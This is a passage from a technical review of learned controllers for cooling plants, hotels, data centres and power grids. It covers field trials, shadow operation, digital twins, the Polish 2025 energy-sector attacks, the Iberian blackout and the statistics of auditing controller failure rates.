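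Suppose the water supplied to the building must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), and the ten networks' average prediction is 44.5 °F. If the spread of their predictions is 0.3 °F, adding it to the average gives 44.8 °F, so the software keeps the combination. If the spread is 0.8 °F, the total is 45.3 °F, and the software discards the combination. The spread does not reveal an error that all ten networks share.

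In 5% of decisions, the software instead picked at random among the surviving combinations, favouring those with low predicted power use and large disagreement among the networks, because these would produce the most informative data. With a decision every five minutes, it ran about 14 of these small experiments a day on an occupied building.

The team retrained the networks daily on the data collected so far, so the trial tested a procedure for producing controllers more than any one controller. A verifier's proof about one day's networks would not have covered the next day's.

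### Comparing like with like

At each site, the learned controller and Trane's conventional one alternated daily for three months. The conventional controller followed hand-written rules, which the engineers had retuned while preparing the plant, so it was probably a stronger baseline than the rules in an average building. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each change of controller, when the plant still showed the effects of the previous one. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

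An invented example shows why the sorting matters.

| Weather | Conventional: average power | Conventional: hours | Learned: average power | Learned: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 100 kW | 60 | 85 kW | 40 |
| Hot | 200 kW | 40 | 190 kW | 60 |

The learned controller uses 15% less power than the conventional one in cool weather and 5% less in hot weather. Weighting the two equally gives a fair average saving of 10%. Its average over all hours is nevertheless 6% higher, at 148 kW compared with 140 kW, because it ran during more of the hot hours.

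Sorting by load also guards against a false saving. A controller can cut energy use by cooling the building less, but this also lowers the measured load. Those hours are then compared with other low-load hours, so most of the apparent saving disappears. The energy figures would still not show that the people inside were too warm.

The learned controller saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other, but Luo and colleagues report no uncertainty interval for either figure. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. When it was hot and demand was high, the machines ran close to capacity, so the controller had few options. The savings also grew during the trial, but the team could not separate the effects of more data, software fixes and autumn weather.

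Part of the improvement came from running the cooling towers harder. This made the condenser water colder, so the chillers used less power, and that saving outweighed the extra power the towers used. The reward counted only energy, so changes in the towers' water consumption did not affect it. Ullah and colleagues found that none of the 28 control studies they coded accounted for water withdrawal.

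### Limits that managers could not list

The controller's constraints took more work to specify than its objective. The final specification contained 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint limits a setting, such as a chiller's target temperature, and the software can guarantee it by never proposing a value outside the limit. An observation constraint limits a later measurement, such as the temperature at a sensor in the pipe. The controller could respect observation constraints only as far as its predictions were accurate.

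The facility managers could tell whether a situation violated a constraint, but they could not list every constraint in advance. Nobody had asked them to before, because the conventional controller's rules produced acceptable behaviour without an explicit list of constraints. The team also found it very hard to get managers to quantify how bad small violations were, so it could not simply subtract a penalty from the reward.

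Some limits were complicated even when people knew them. One upper limit on a temperature $T$ slides from a higher level $A$ down to a lower level $B$, and can be written as

$$T \le \min\big(C,\; 3 + A - s\,(A-B)\big)$$

in which $A$, $B$ and $C$ are readings or values chosen by the manager. The fraction $s$ rises from 0 to 1 as another quantity crosses a set range, and it stays at 0 below that range and at 1 above it. The limit therefore falls from 3 degrees above $A$ to 3 degrees above $B$, and it never exceeds $C$. A manager who works by such a rule every day may never have seen it as an equation.

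Constraints that looked sensible individually could conflict. Sometimes the filtering left no allowed combination, and the team had to trace which limits contradicted each other. In other cases, engineers compared the two controllers' decisions and found that the conventional controller took actions that the written limits forbade the learned one. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. Some observation limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The learned controller kept to the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the conventional one did.

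The errors that Luo and colleagues describe are all limits that were too strict or contradictory. Such errors are easy to notice because they stop the controller or waste energy. When a limit is missing, the controller runs smoothly, perhaps with better savings, and nobody notices the omission unless someone sees the result and objects. A specification corrected only for the errors that are easy to notice can therefore become steadily looser without anyone finding out what it lacks.

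The team kept some decisions away from the learned model. Hand-written rules chose the number of chillers, because the model predicted only 15 minutes ahead and a chiller was allowed to switch on or off at most once every two hours. The learned controller also never controlled the order in which chillers take turns during the trial, which has to balance their running time over several weeks.

### A model that ignored its own actions

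The first networks predicted energy use well but were useless for control. They had learned from less than a year of records in which the conventional controller ran the plant. That controller always chose the same settings in the same conditions, and many settings never changed. The networks could therefore predict energy use from weather and load alone, and their predictions did not depend on the settings. The learned controller chooses settings by comparing these predictions, so all 100,000 combinations looked equally good.

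Ordinary accuracy tests missed this because the test records came from the same rules. If the conventional controller always runs two chillers at high load, the energy that one chiller would have used is not identifiable from its records.

Luo and colleagues found the fault with what they call unit tests, a term borrowed from software engineering. An engineer changes one setting in a recorded situation and checks whether the predicted energy use changes as it should. For example, in records from similar weather, two chillers used more energy than one when the load was about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), but less when it was 800 tons. The early models' predictions did not change with the number of chillers.

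The team collected a few dozen such relationships from experts and data, then combined the errors into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, the team gave each part of the network only the inputs that mattered for its prediction. They later discarded all the conventional controller's records, although these outnumbered the learned controller's by about ten to one. Ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse as the unit tests improved, and in those cases an acceptance test based on prediction error alone would have favoured the wrong model.

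The unit tests can only cover relationships that somebody already knows or can extract from the data. They are still useful evidence, because an operator can run them before the controller acts on the plant.

### When two sensors disagree

The plant's measurements also changed during the trial. Temperature sensors drifted out of calibration, and their readings jumped when staff recalibrated them. Some sensors stuck at one value, and others used different units from the limits set on their readings.

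One case of drift shows how compliance can depend on which sensor is used. Each chiller had a sensor for the water it produced, and a master sensor measured the water in the shared supply pipe. The 45 °F limit applied to the master sensor. A chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the master, so when the chiller was set to 45 °F, the master read 43 °F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the master reading to 45 °F and saved energy.

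Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the master sensor is accurate. If the chiller's sensor is the accurate one, the water was at 47 °F, and the records would show full compliance while the building received water 2 °F too warm. The two readings alone can't show which sensor is wrong, so an engineer has to check them against a third thermometer.

### Handing control back

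The conventional controller ran the plant by default. The plant accepted the learned controller's recommendations only after Trane, the operator of the building management system, had flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action because of a bug or conflicting limits. Staff on either side could also stop the learned controller whenever they felt uncomfortable with its recommendations. After such a stop, Trane had to flip the switch again by hand.

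This arrangement protected the buildings but makes the results harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the plant reverted. If they also excluded the two hours after each automatic handover, the comparison omits the time the conventional controller spent restoring normal operation. An operator who repeats the trial should record every reversion, its cause and the energy used in recovery.

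During the trial, the engineers who built the controller regularly compared its decisions with the conventional ones, repaired software and adjusted limits. The savings therefore came from the software and the engineers' work together. Building owners who buy the software without this support would need to run their own trial to find out how much it saves.

### Two months with a slow building

Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024), in *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, tested their controller in a building that is heated and cooled through its own structure. The structure stores heat and responds slowly, so the effects of a bad decision may take hours to appear. They therefore trained the controller on a simplified model before connecting it to the building.

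Silvestri and colleagues ran the learned controller for a two-month cooling season and compared it with the best of their rule-based controllers. They report that it improved indoor temperature control by 68% without using more energy. This is good evidence that it outperforms those rules, but it used 29% more energy than an idealised model predictive controller that held temperatures about equally well.

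A later test shows that the choice of objective can determine which controller is better. In *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues compared a learned controller with, among others, a conventional proportional-integral controller. The conventional controller had fewer temperature violations but used 45% more energy. It is the better choice if avoiding the extra violations is worth more than 45% of the learned controller's energy bill. The trial measured violations and energy use, but someone who knows the occupants has to decide how much avoiding the violations is worth.

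### Shadow operation in a hotel

Before giving a controller any authority, an operator can run it in shadow mode. The controller receives live readings and logs the commands it would give, while the existing controller keeps running the plant. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system that has reached this stage. In each building, a small computer runs three learning programs. One forecasts temperatures, another chooses how far to open each chilled-water valve, and the third estimates how much energy the hotel would have used under its old controls. The valve program does the work of a local control loop instead of choosing setpoints for one.

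Ali and colleagues call this a production system, and its forecaster performed well on 18 months of hotel data, but its valve controller has never moved a valve in a real hotel. Since 19 September 2026 it has run in shadow on 104 units while the existing controller operates the valves, so its effects on comfort and energy use are unknown. For example, if it would close a valve at noon but the existing controller leaves it open, the room stays at 22 °C and the records don't show how warm it would have become.

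Shadow operation can still reveal faults. The valve controller responded within 0.2 seconds, and its proposed valve openings generally rose as rooms got warmer. But for fan-coil units, the small units that cool individual rooms, its proposals tended to swing between extremes. The fans in these units were off in 23% of the five-minute cycles, although the records the team had worked from showed them always on. The energy meter also needed repair, so the team could not yet compute an energy result.

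An earlier stage of the project ran into the same confusion of cause and habit as the 2022 trial. The researchers had built a simulator of the hotel that looked up similar moments in its records. In those records valves open when rooms are hot, so for some units the simulator treated an open valve as a sign of heat. In the simulator of a second hotel, energy use fell as valves opened on 26 of 45 units, although the hotel's records showed the two rising together. The team corrected the energy calculation and later replaced the simulator-based approach with a version that learns each night from recorded decisions and their results. That version has also run only in shadow mode.

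In their reward function, Ali and colleagues give no bonus for using less energy than a target, because a controller could earn it by keeping the valve closed while the room overheated. They subtract a small amount for moving the valve, which helps limit wear.

The rules for leaving shadow operation are less cautious. The software can promote a unit to active control after five hours if it predicts a violation rate below 40%, and it automatically demotes the unit when the measured rate reaches 60%. An operator must separately mark the unit as live before any command reaches the valve. The thresholds may be this high because the comfort band is narrow. In a simulated comparison on one unit, the learned controller reduced comfort violations from 57.4% to 42.3%. An operator should still establish how a violation affects guests before relying on these thresholds.

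For the active trial, Ali and colleagues plan to alternate days. They calculate that measuring a 10% saving to within half its size, at 68% confidence, would take about four weeks. A 5% saving would take about four months, because an effect half as large needs four times as much data.

Alternating between the old and learned controls from day to day is safer than relying only on an estimate of what the old controls would have used. In one 43-day check, the team's estimate was off by 7.85% after the hotel's energy use had risen for reasons the model did not include. An error of that size could hide most of a 9% saving or show a saving where there was none.

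### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model of one particular plant that software keeps updating with the plant's measurements. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe an early stage in which the twin only monitors and diagnoses, and a later one in which it suggests setpoints for the existing control loops. In both stages, the operator can try a command on the twin before sending it to the plant.

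Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, built a digital twin of a real data centre. In their design, before an action reaches the plant, software tests it in the twin, replaces it with the nearest safe action if it is unsafe, and can ask an expert for approval. A policy that controlled only the air-handling units used 3.08% less cooling power than conventional rules, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature used 4.09% less. Both kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C and its relative humidity between 30% and 60% throughout. All these results were obtained in the twin, although the abstract refers to case studies on a real-world cooling system.

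The twin matched historical measurements closely, with an average error of 1.86% for the power of the whole cooling plant. This supports trusting the twin in conditions like those in the records, but the learned policies chose lower airflow than the conventional rules, and one also chose colder water. The 2022 trial showed that a model can be accurate for the old controller's settings and wrong about new ones. The twin's heat-transfer equations should help it extrapolate, but only a test on the plant can show how much they help.

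Zhang and colleagues also cite a theorem that limits how far a policy's performance in a model can differ from its performance in reality. One term in the limit is

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in size, and $\alpha$ is the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of just 0.01, the term is $198\,R_{\max}$. Total discounted rewards can only lie between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $100\,R_{\max}$, so the theorem then rules out almost nothing. It explains why a better twin helps, but it cannot certify a realistic one.

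*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) estimates possible energy savings without touching the plant, by replaying a year of records from Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States, through a model. Jadhav and Liu fitted the model to the power used for cooling and other support equipment, and counted any power above its prediction as waste. This waste came to about 85 MWh for 2023, and they estimate that small setpoint changes could have recovered up to 96% of it.

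The model's errors could account for that waste. Its average error was 0.026 MW. If its predictions were too high as often and by as much as they were too low, actual power would exceed the prediction by an average of 0.013 MW, counting intervals with no excess as zero. Over the roughly 8,300 hours of data, this adds up to about 108 MWh, more than the reported waste. A trial with the proposed setpoints would show whether any of the saving is real. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) provides a detailed simulation of the same cooling system for comparing controllers, but it also doesn't test them on the real plant.

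### Rare failures, slow wear and discomfort

The 2022 trial is good evidence about average energy use at two plants over three months, and about how often the controllers broke written limits. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the year, because one site's results ran only from 19 July to 1 November, missing winter and spring. Luo and colleagues expected the controller to generalise across the year because the weather varied during the trials, but this is a prediction. A trial this short may also miss rare events such as a chiller failure during a heatwave. An audit's design would need to address how many uneventful days are enough to support a claim about rare failures.

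The trial's three months are also too short to show much wear, because scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months to years. Alternating the controllers by day makes the energy comparison fair, but it makes wear nearly impossible to attribute to either controller because both use the same machines. If the learned controller strained a compressor on Monday, the conventional one would run the damaged compressor on Tuesday and use more energy as well, so the difference between them might not change. A company that wants evidence about wear could give each controller one of two matched chillers for a year or more and inspect both at the end.

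Discomfort can also go unrecorded. Luo and colleagues judged comfort by whether the plant stayed within the managers' constraints, but a flat far from the plant can be too warm even when the supply water is at the right temperature. Comfort depends on more than temperature. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a survey of two Norwegian buildings in which poor air quality and lack of natural light each scored 9 out of 10 for importance, and uncomfortable temperature scored 8.

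Complaints would capture some of the occupants' discomfort, but a tenant who was too warm on Monday may not call until Tuesday, when the other controller is running. The operator could instead ask a sample of occupants the same short question every afternoon, without telling them which controller is running. If the building stores heat in its structure, the operator would have to switch controllers only every week or two, so that heat stored under one controller is not counted against the other.

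## Operating records and incident investigations

Years of operating records could be better evidence than any trial, because they cover winters, equipment faults and attacks that a three-month trial can miss. However, most of these records belong to the companies that run or sell the controllers, and those companies publish little that allows a fair comparison. Official investigators publish much more, but only after something has gone wrong.

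### Learned controllers in daily operation

The best-known example on a power grid is Grid Mind, from a research institute of State Grid, the Chinese network company. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced it with tests on a simulated 200-bus grid. State Grid then installed a prototype in a control centre in Jiangsu province. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reports that the prototype exchanges data with the centre's software every five minutes. It takes under a second to find settings meant to keep voltages within limits and reduce the energy lost in the lines.

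Grid Mind's developers report these results themselves, based on calculations on snapshots of the real grid. Each calculation compares the voltages and losses in a network model before and after a proposed action. It can show that the action is good if the model is right, but it doesn't require anyone to carry out the action. Software installed in a control centre might only advise the dispatchers. To judge Grid Mind as a controller, an outsider would need a log of each proposal, whether anyone applied it, and the voltages afterwards.

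Dubai's state utility, DEWA, and the manufacturer Siemens Energy have announced an AI-based controller for a gas turbine at the Jebel Ali power station. It is meant to adjust the turbine directly, not just advise operators. The claims about its performance come from these two organisations, which both have a stake in the project. Checking those claims would require a matched comparison like the one in the 2022 cooling trial and inspections of the turbine's hottest parts for wear.

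Traffic signals have a longer public record, but some of the best evidence concerns software that plans instead of learning. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013) tested SURTRAC, which controls the lights directly by calculating a schedule for approaching vehicles. They reported that average travel times at nine junctions in Pittsburgh fell by over 25% compared with the existing signal timings. Google's Green Light finds patterns in driving data and recommends new timings, but city engineers decide whether to use them. Google reports a potential for up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions. Both figures are best cases, and neither includes pedestrians' waiting time.

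In *Gigawatt-hour Scale Savings on a Budget of Zero*, Kazmi, Mehmood and colleagues (2018) report that a learned controller that decided when to heat the water in 32 Dutch houses used roughly 20% less energy for hot water with no loss of comfort. Besides comfort, another unwritten aim is to prevent the growth of *Legionella* bacteria, which can grow in water that is stored too cool. Neither an energy meter nor a satisfied occupant would reveal them.

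Software already trades and dispatches power from large batteries automatically. Tesla sells a product called Autobidder that combines machine learning with conventional optimisation. Records of bids, manual overrides and battery wear would show whether a controller like the one on the battery street serves any objective besides reducing the energy bill, but the owners of such fleets have commercial reasons to keep those records private.

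### Thirty power sites lose their remote control

The two investigations below cover a series of attacks in Poland in December 2025 and the blackout of Spain and Portugal in April 2025. Neither names a learned controller, and no later official investigation appears to have found one among the causes of a failure in this kind of infrastructure. This is weak evidence of safety, because few learned controllers have direct authority over such equipment, and an investigator might not record how a controller's rule was made. The two cases still matter because learned controllers would use the same communication links and work under the same kinds of rules.

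On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, an attacker damaged equipment at at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national computer-security response teams, traces the damage to the substations that connect the farms to the grid. These substations are usually unstaffed, and in each one a remote terminal unit sends readings to the regional grid operator and receives the operator's commands.

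At every site, the attacker could reach the firewall's remote-access page from the internet, and logging in required only a password. CERT Polska could not recover complete logs, so it is unclear how the attacker got into each firewall. Some of the firewalls had known security flaws for long periods. Companies in the industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attacker access to several.

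Once inside, the attacker needed little more than the default passwords set by manufacturers or installers. On most farms, the attacker used a default account to load corrupted firmware onto the remote terminal unit, which then restarted endlessly. On units from another manufacturer, the attacker deleted the files. Every site also had converters that linked older serial equipment to the network, and the attacker reset these, changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses. The order of the damage suggests that the attack was at least partly automated.

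The shared defaults affected how much damage the attack did. At some substations, the computer that displayed the plant's condition had a default administrator password, and the attacker logged in and used malware to destroy its data. Where the password was different, the attacker tried to guess it and failed, and the data remained intact.

The grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating. The broken terminal units carried information and commands, and the turbines and solar inverters evidently did not need a constant supply of either. The attacker destroyed this link without using it to order a shutdown. CERT Polska warns that the attacker's access was enough to put generation at risk, although losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid that day. Generation continued even at two sites where the attacker disabled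 relays that detect and isolate electrical faults.

A lost link might disrupt a battery fleet more than a wind farm. A wind farm can keep producing whatever the wind allows, but a battery that holds 10 kWh and keeps following its last command to discharge at 5 kW is empty after two hours. Each battery therefore needs its own fallback controller, such as a rule that returns it to a fixed reserve. The operator should test that rule by cutting off many homes at once, because a central policy that suddenly loses most of its readings also operates outside its usual conditions.

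The firmware attack is relevant to updates too, because an account that can replace a device's firmware may also be able to replace a learned policy stored on it. Newer versions of the terminal unit's firmware could check an update's digital signature, but none of the affected sites had switched this check on. Even if they had, attackers could have bypassed it through a known flaw that the manufacturer fixed in a later version.

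### From a wind farm to a heating plant

The same day's attacks also hit two combined heat and power plants. The larger one supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The attacker had been stealing information from that plant for months before trying to wipe its computers. Security software stopped the malware after it had started on more than 100 machines.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did lose equipment. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs how the attacker got in through a wind farm owned by someone else:

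1. The attacker entered the wind farm's network through its firewall.
2. From there, the attacker logged into a mobile router that the farm used to communicate with the grid operator.
3. The router had a SIM card for the grid operator's private mobile network, which let any connected device contact any other.
4. The attacker scanned this network and found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password.
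5. That controller was also connected to the plant's internal network, which the attacker explored for a week.
6. On 29 December, the attacker stopped several of the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system.

The staff responded quickly, and no customer lost heat or electricity. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that took this route, but its survey found that the network setting behind it was common in Poland.

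The wind farm had met the grid operator's security requirement by using a serial link between its terminal unit and the router, which makes it harder to attack the grid operator through the substation. But the grid operator had set no requirement for the router's administration page, which the installer had connected to the farm's ordinary network, so an auditor who checked only the serial link would have approved the site.

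The plant's managers first blamed a mistake by contractors working there, and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. An operator could just as easily blame a strange command from a learned controller on a sensor fault or a recent repair. Duties to report incidents help only if they cover failures not yet explained.

Staff reset the locked controllers to factory settings and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but also destroyed the evidence in the controllers' logs. The attacker had wrecked the device used to get in. Investigators recovered the login times from the wind farm's router only because its older software kept some records through a factory reset. They took more than three months to reconstruct the attack. With a learned controller, they would also need the exact neural network weights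 in use and the inputs the controller received, so an operator has to keep copies where neither an attacker nor a repair crew will erase them.

The malware that the attacker used against a manufacturing company on the same day contained a function that CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote. The function was meant to destroy files faster than simple overwriting would, but it was slower.

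### How the Iberian voltage rose

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the electricity systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. European grid operators and regulators set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. It was the first blackout in Europe in which plants disconnected when the voltage was too high.

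Reactive power is the key to what happened. Devices that absorb it lower the local voltage, and devices that produce it raise the voltage. A transmission line does both. As Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains, the amount a line produces grows with the square of its voltage $V$, and the amount it absorbs grows with the square of its current $I$. The net production is therefore roughly

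$$Q_{\text{line}} = bV^2 - xI^2$$

where $b$ and $x$ depend on the line. When a line carries less current, the second term shrinks and the voltage rises.

In the half hour before the collapse, the grid had two periods of oscillation in power and voltage. Operators followed an agreed Franco-Spanish procedure to calm them. They reduced exports to France and reconnected switched-off lines, which left less current in each line. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. The procedure calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage.

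The voltage was still within limits at 12:32. The sequence that followed, compiled from Bialek and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, took less than 90 seconds.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units disconnect or cut back, for unknown reasons | 208 MW |
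| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Net demand on the local networks rises | about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, along with the plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | More wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
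| 12:33:24 | The last link to France opens | |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power and stopped sending current through the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which led more plants to disconnect.

The cause of the first oscillation is less certain. Bialek attributes it to the controls of one unnamed renewable plant, and does not describe those controls as learned. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, points out that this type of oscillation can occur when several electronic devices interact, even if none is faulty, and that the panel did not fully determine what was interacting. If Agora's explanation applies, testing each plant alone might not have revealed the problem. ENTSO-E's board chair said in October 2025 that nothing in the findings indicated a cyber-attack, according to The Sun (Malaysia).

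### Plants that followed the rule while the voltage rose

Most Spanish wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, which means that they kept reactive power in constant proportion to the active power they generated. With $P$ for active power and $Q$ for the reactive power absorbed, a plant followed

$$Q = kP$$

and the voltage does not appear in this rule. Take an invented plant with $k = 0.2$. At 100 MW, it absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output falls to 60 MW, it absorbs only 12, even if the voltage is already too high and the grid needs it to absorb more. A plant that controls voltage would instead follow something like

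$$Q = Q_0 + m\,(V - V_{\text{target}})$$

with $m$ above zero, so it absorbs more as the voltage rises, up to the limit of its equipment. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) lists the missing response from renewable plants among the main factors in the collapse.

These plants were complying with the rules. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator, states that operation at a fixed power factor complied with a royal decree of 2014. The American research institute EPRI (2025) notes that Spain had long required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control but had not used the capability. Trade associations quoted by Strategic Energy Europe claim that renewable plants were not legally allowed to take part in voltage control. The grid operator and the trade associations both have an interest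 in who gets the blame, but the accounts agree that the plants were not controlling voltage and that the rules did not require them to.

The Spanish operator had already identified this gap in the specification and was waiting for the regulator to approve new requirements, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). Portugal expected wind and solar plants above 1 MW to help control voltage, and it had no voltage problem of its own until the Spanish collapse pulled its grid down. This comparison supports the panel's explanation, though the two grids differ in other ways, including Portugal's lower maximum voltage limit.

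A proof that every renewable plant kept to $Q = kP$ would have held for each plant until it disconnected. A fleet of learned controllers could have the same problem. Suppose an operator requires each home battery to keep a fixed ratio between active and reactive power, and a safety filter enforces this perfectly. If a price signal then makes every battery stop charging at once, they all stop absorbing reactive power too, and the feeder's voltage jumps even though every battery has kept to its ratio.

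Other plants broke their rules, which was a separate cause. Some conventional power stations that were supposed to control voltage absorbed less reactive power than the operator requested. Some generators of various kinds had protection settings that disconnected them at voltages they should have tolerated. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and several generating companies, and it had not announced the results when Bialek wrote in August.

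The rule for conventional stations was weak. According to the panel's slides, it required them to match the requested reactive power at least 75% of the time. (Bialek and pv magazine instead describe the shortfall as less than 75% of the requested amount.) The 78 seconds from 12:32:00 are about 0.003% of a month, so a station could have failed for all of them and still met a 75% target for April. The rule also didn't specify how quickly a station should respond, and there was no financial penalty for missing the target. An average target for a learned controller would also allow short failures like this.

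The emergency system also worked as designed. It automatically disconnects some customers when the frequency falls too far, because its designers had planned for a shortage of power. Here, the disconnections removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power and reduced the current in the lines, so the voltage rose further. But Bialek reports that blocking the disconnections would not have prevented the blackout.

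### What the control room could not see

Spanish operators could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power they needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine's account of the final report. They could therefore nominally have enough voltage control without knowing that some of it was missing.

Small rooftop solar systems were also largely invisible to the control room. In the first minute, the local networks drew about 317 MW more from the transmission grid. Part of this was extra demand, because some appliances use more power at a higher voltage, and part was rooftop solar that had disconnected. Measurements from the transmission side give only the total, so 200 MW of lost solar and 117 MW of extra demand would look the same as the reverse. A learned controller with only the control room's readings could not have separated the two causes. Investigators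 later got data from inverter manufacturers, which showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the grid voltage rose.

The operators also had too little time. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Connecting more could have lowered the voltage, but staff had to decide on each connection and make it manually. The panel recommends automatic switching, and in France about half of the reactors can already connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly. A simple threshold rule can control this switching, so the blackout isn't evidence that the grid needed a learned controller.

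Parts of the record were still incomplete after months of work. The panel could not determine why most of the plants in the last group of disconnections had tripped. Red Eléctrica (2025) said it lacked the information to assess how the emergency disconnections had worked on the local networks. The panel wants a permanent framework for sharing data so that legal negotiations do not delay the next investigation.

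### The same setting in many places

Both events show the danger of treating many sites as independent when they share a setting. In Poland, default passwords let one attacker repeat the same steps at farm after farm. In Spain, the fixed power factor made many plants absorb less reactive power whenever they reduced their output. Installing one learned policy in a thousand homes links them in a similar way, because an input that causes an error in one copy will probably cause errors in the others.

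A shared threshold can turn a small disturbance into a large one. Suppose ten battery sites each absorb reactive power and disconnect when the voltage exceeds 1.10 times nominal, and each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.002 of nominal. If the voltage drifts just above 1.10, all ten disconnect and raise it by another 0.02. If the thresholds were instead 0.005 apart, starting at 1.10, the first disconnection would raise the voltage to just over 1.102. This is below the second threshold of 1.105, so the cascade would stop. Thresholds only 0.001 apart would not stop it, because each disconnection would raise the voltage past the next threshold.

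The drawback of spreading the thresholds is that the last site needs equipment that tolerates 1.145 times the nominal voltage. An operator could also vary the delay before each site disconnects, which gives other equipment time to bring the voltage down. A learned policy may have no written threshold to adjust, because the network's weights determine when it switches from one action to another. The operator can find the switching point by feeding the policy a slowly rising voltage and recording where the command changes, then repeating this for different charge levels and prices. A simulation with all the homes connected to one feeder would show whether the changes come close enough together to trigger one another.

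## Audits, standards and legal duties

An auditor checks whether the evidence supports the claims made for a controller that someone else built. Part of the work is statistical, because a record without failures proves less than it seems to. The rest is comparing documents and test results with standards or laws, most of which concern harms that have already been listed.

### How much a clean record proves

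Suppose an auditor picks 300 of a controller's decisions at random and finds no violation. By the same rule that applies to randomly sampled operating conditions, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. To show that a rate is below $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$, the number of clean checks must be at least

$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

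For serious failures, operators want a rate well below 1%. Establishing a bound of one bad day in 10,000 takes about 30,000 days without a bad one, or 82 years at one site. A single bad day in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,400 days, or 130 years.

Suppose a company runs the same software at 1,000 sites in one region, and the software fails at every site during a kind of heatwave that comes on one day in 100. If days are independent, a 30-day month has a 74% chance of containing no such day. In a month without one, the company would record 30,000 site-days without a failure and claim a failure rate below 0.01%, when the true rate is 1%. Its records cover only 30 independent days of weather, which support an upper bound of about 9.5%.

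The extra sites do provide evidence about local causes, such as a drifting sensor or a badly wired pump. A common rough correction counts $m$ sites with correlation $\rho$ as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 1,000 sites count as about 10, so a month of records is worth about 300 days. Statisticians derived this formula for averages, so it is only a guide for rare failures, and an auditor seldom knows $\rho$ in advance. The wind and solar farms in the Polish attacks looked separate until an attacker used their default passwords.

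Random selection can restore some of the lost independence. If technicians test the capacity of 300 batteries chosen at random from a fleet of 1,000 and find none worn past an agreed limit, the company can claim with 95% confidence that under 1% of the fleet is worn past that limit. Because the batteries were chosen at random, the claim holds even though they all run the same policy. However, it applies only to the fleet's condition on the day of the test, not after another summer.

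These figures assume that an inspection detects every violation present. If it detects a violation only with probability $q$, then 300 clean checks show only that $q\,p$ is below 1%, where $p$ is the true violation rate. The bound on $p$ doubles to 2% when $q = 0.5$, and when $q = 0$ no number of checks gives a bound. For example, checking energy bills can't reveal an owner's annoyance at finding the battery empty, so $q = 0$ in that case.

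A company can estimate $q$ by planting known faults. If inspectors find 10 of 20, $q$ is at least 0.30 with 95% confidence, which raises the bound on $p$ to about 3.3%. The combined confidence is at least 90%, because either estimate could be wrong. The planted faults must be about as hard to find as real ones.

### Random checks on a working grid

To meet the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep operating after the loss of any one component, an operator should test each proposed action against every credible outage. A full calculation for every outage takes too long to repeat for each action, so operators use a fast linear approximation to decide which outages look harmless and skip the full calculation for those.

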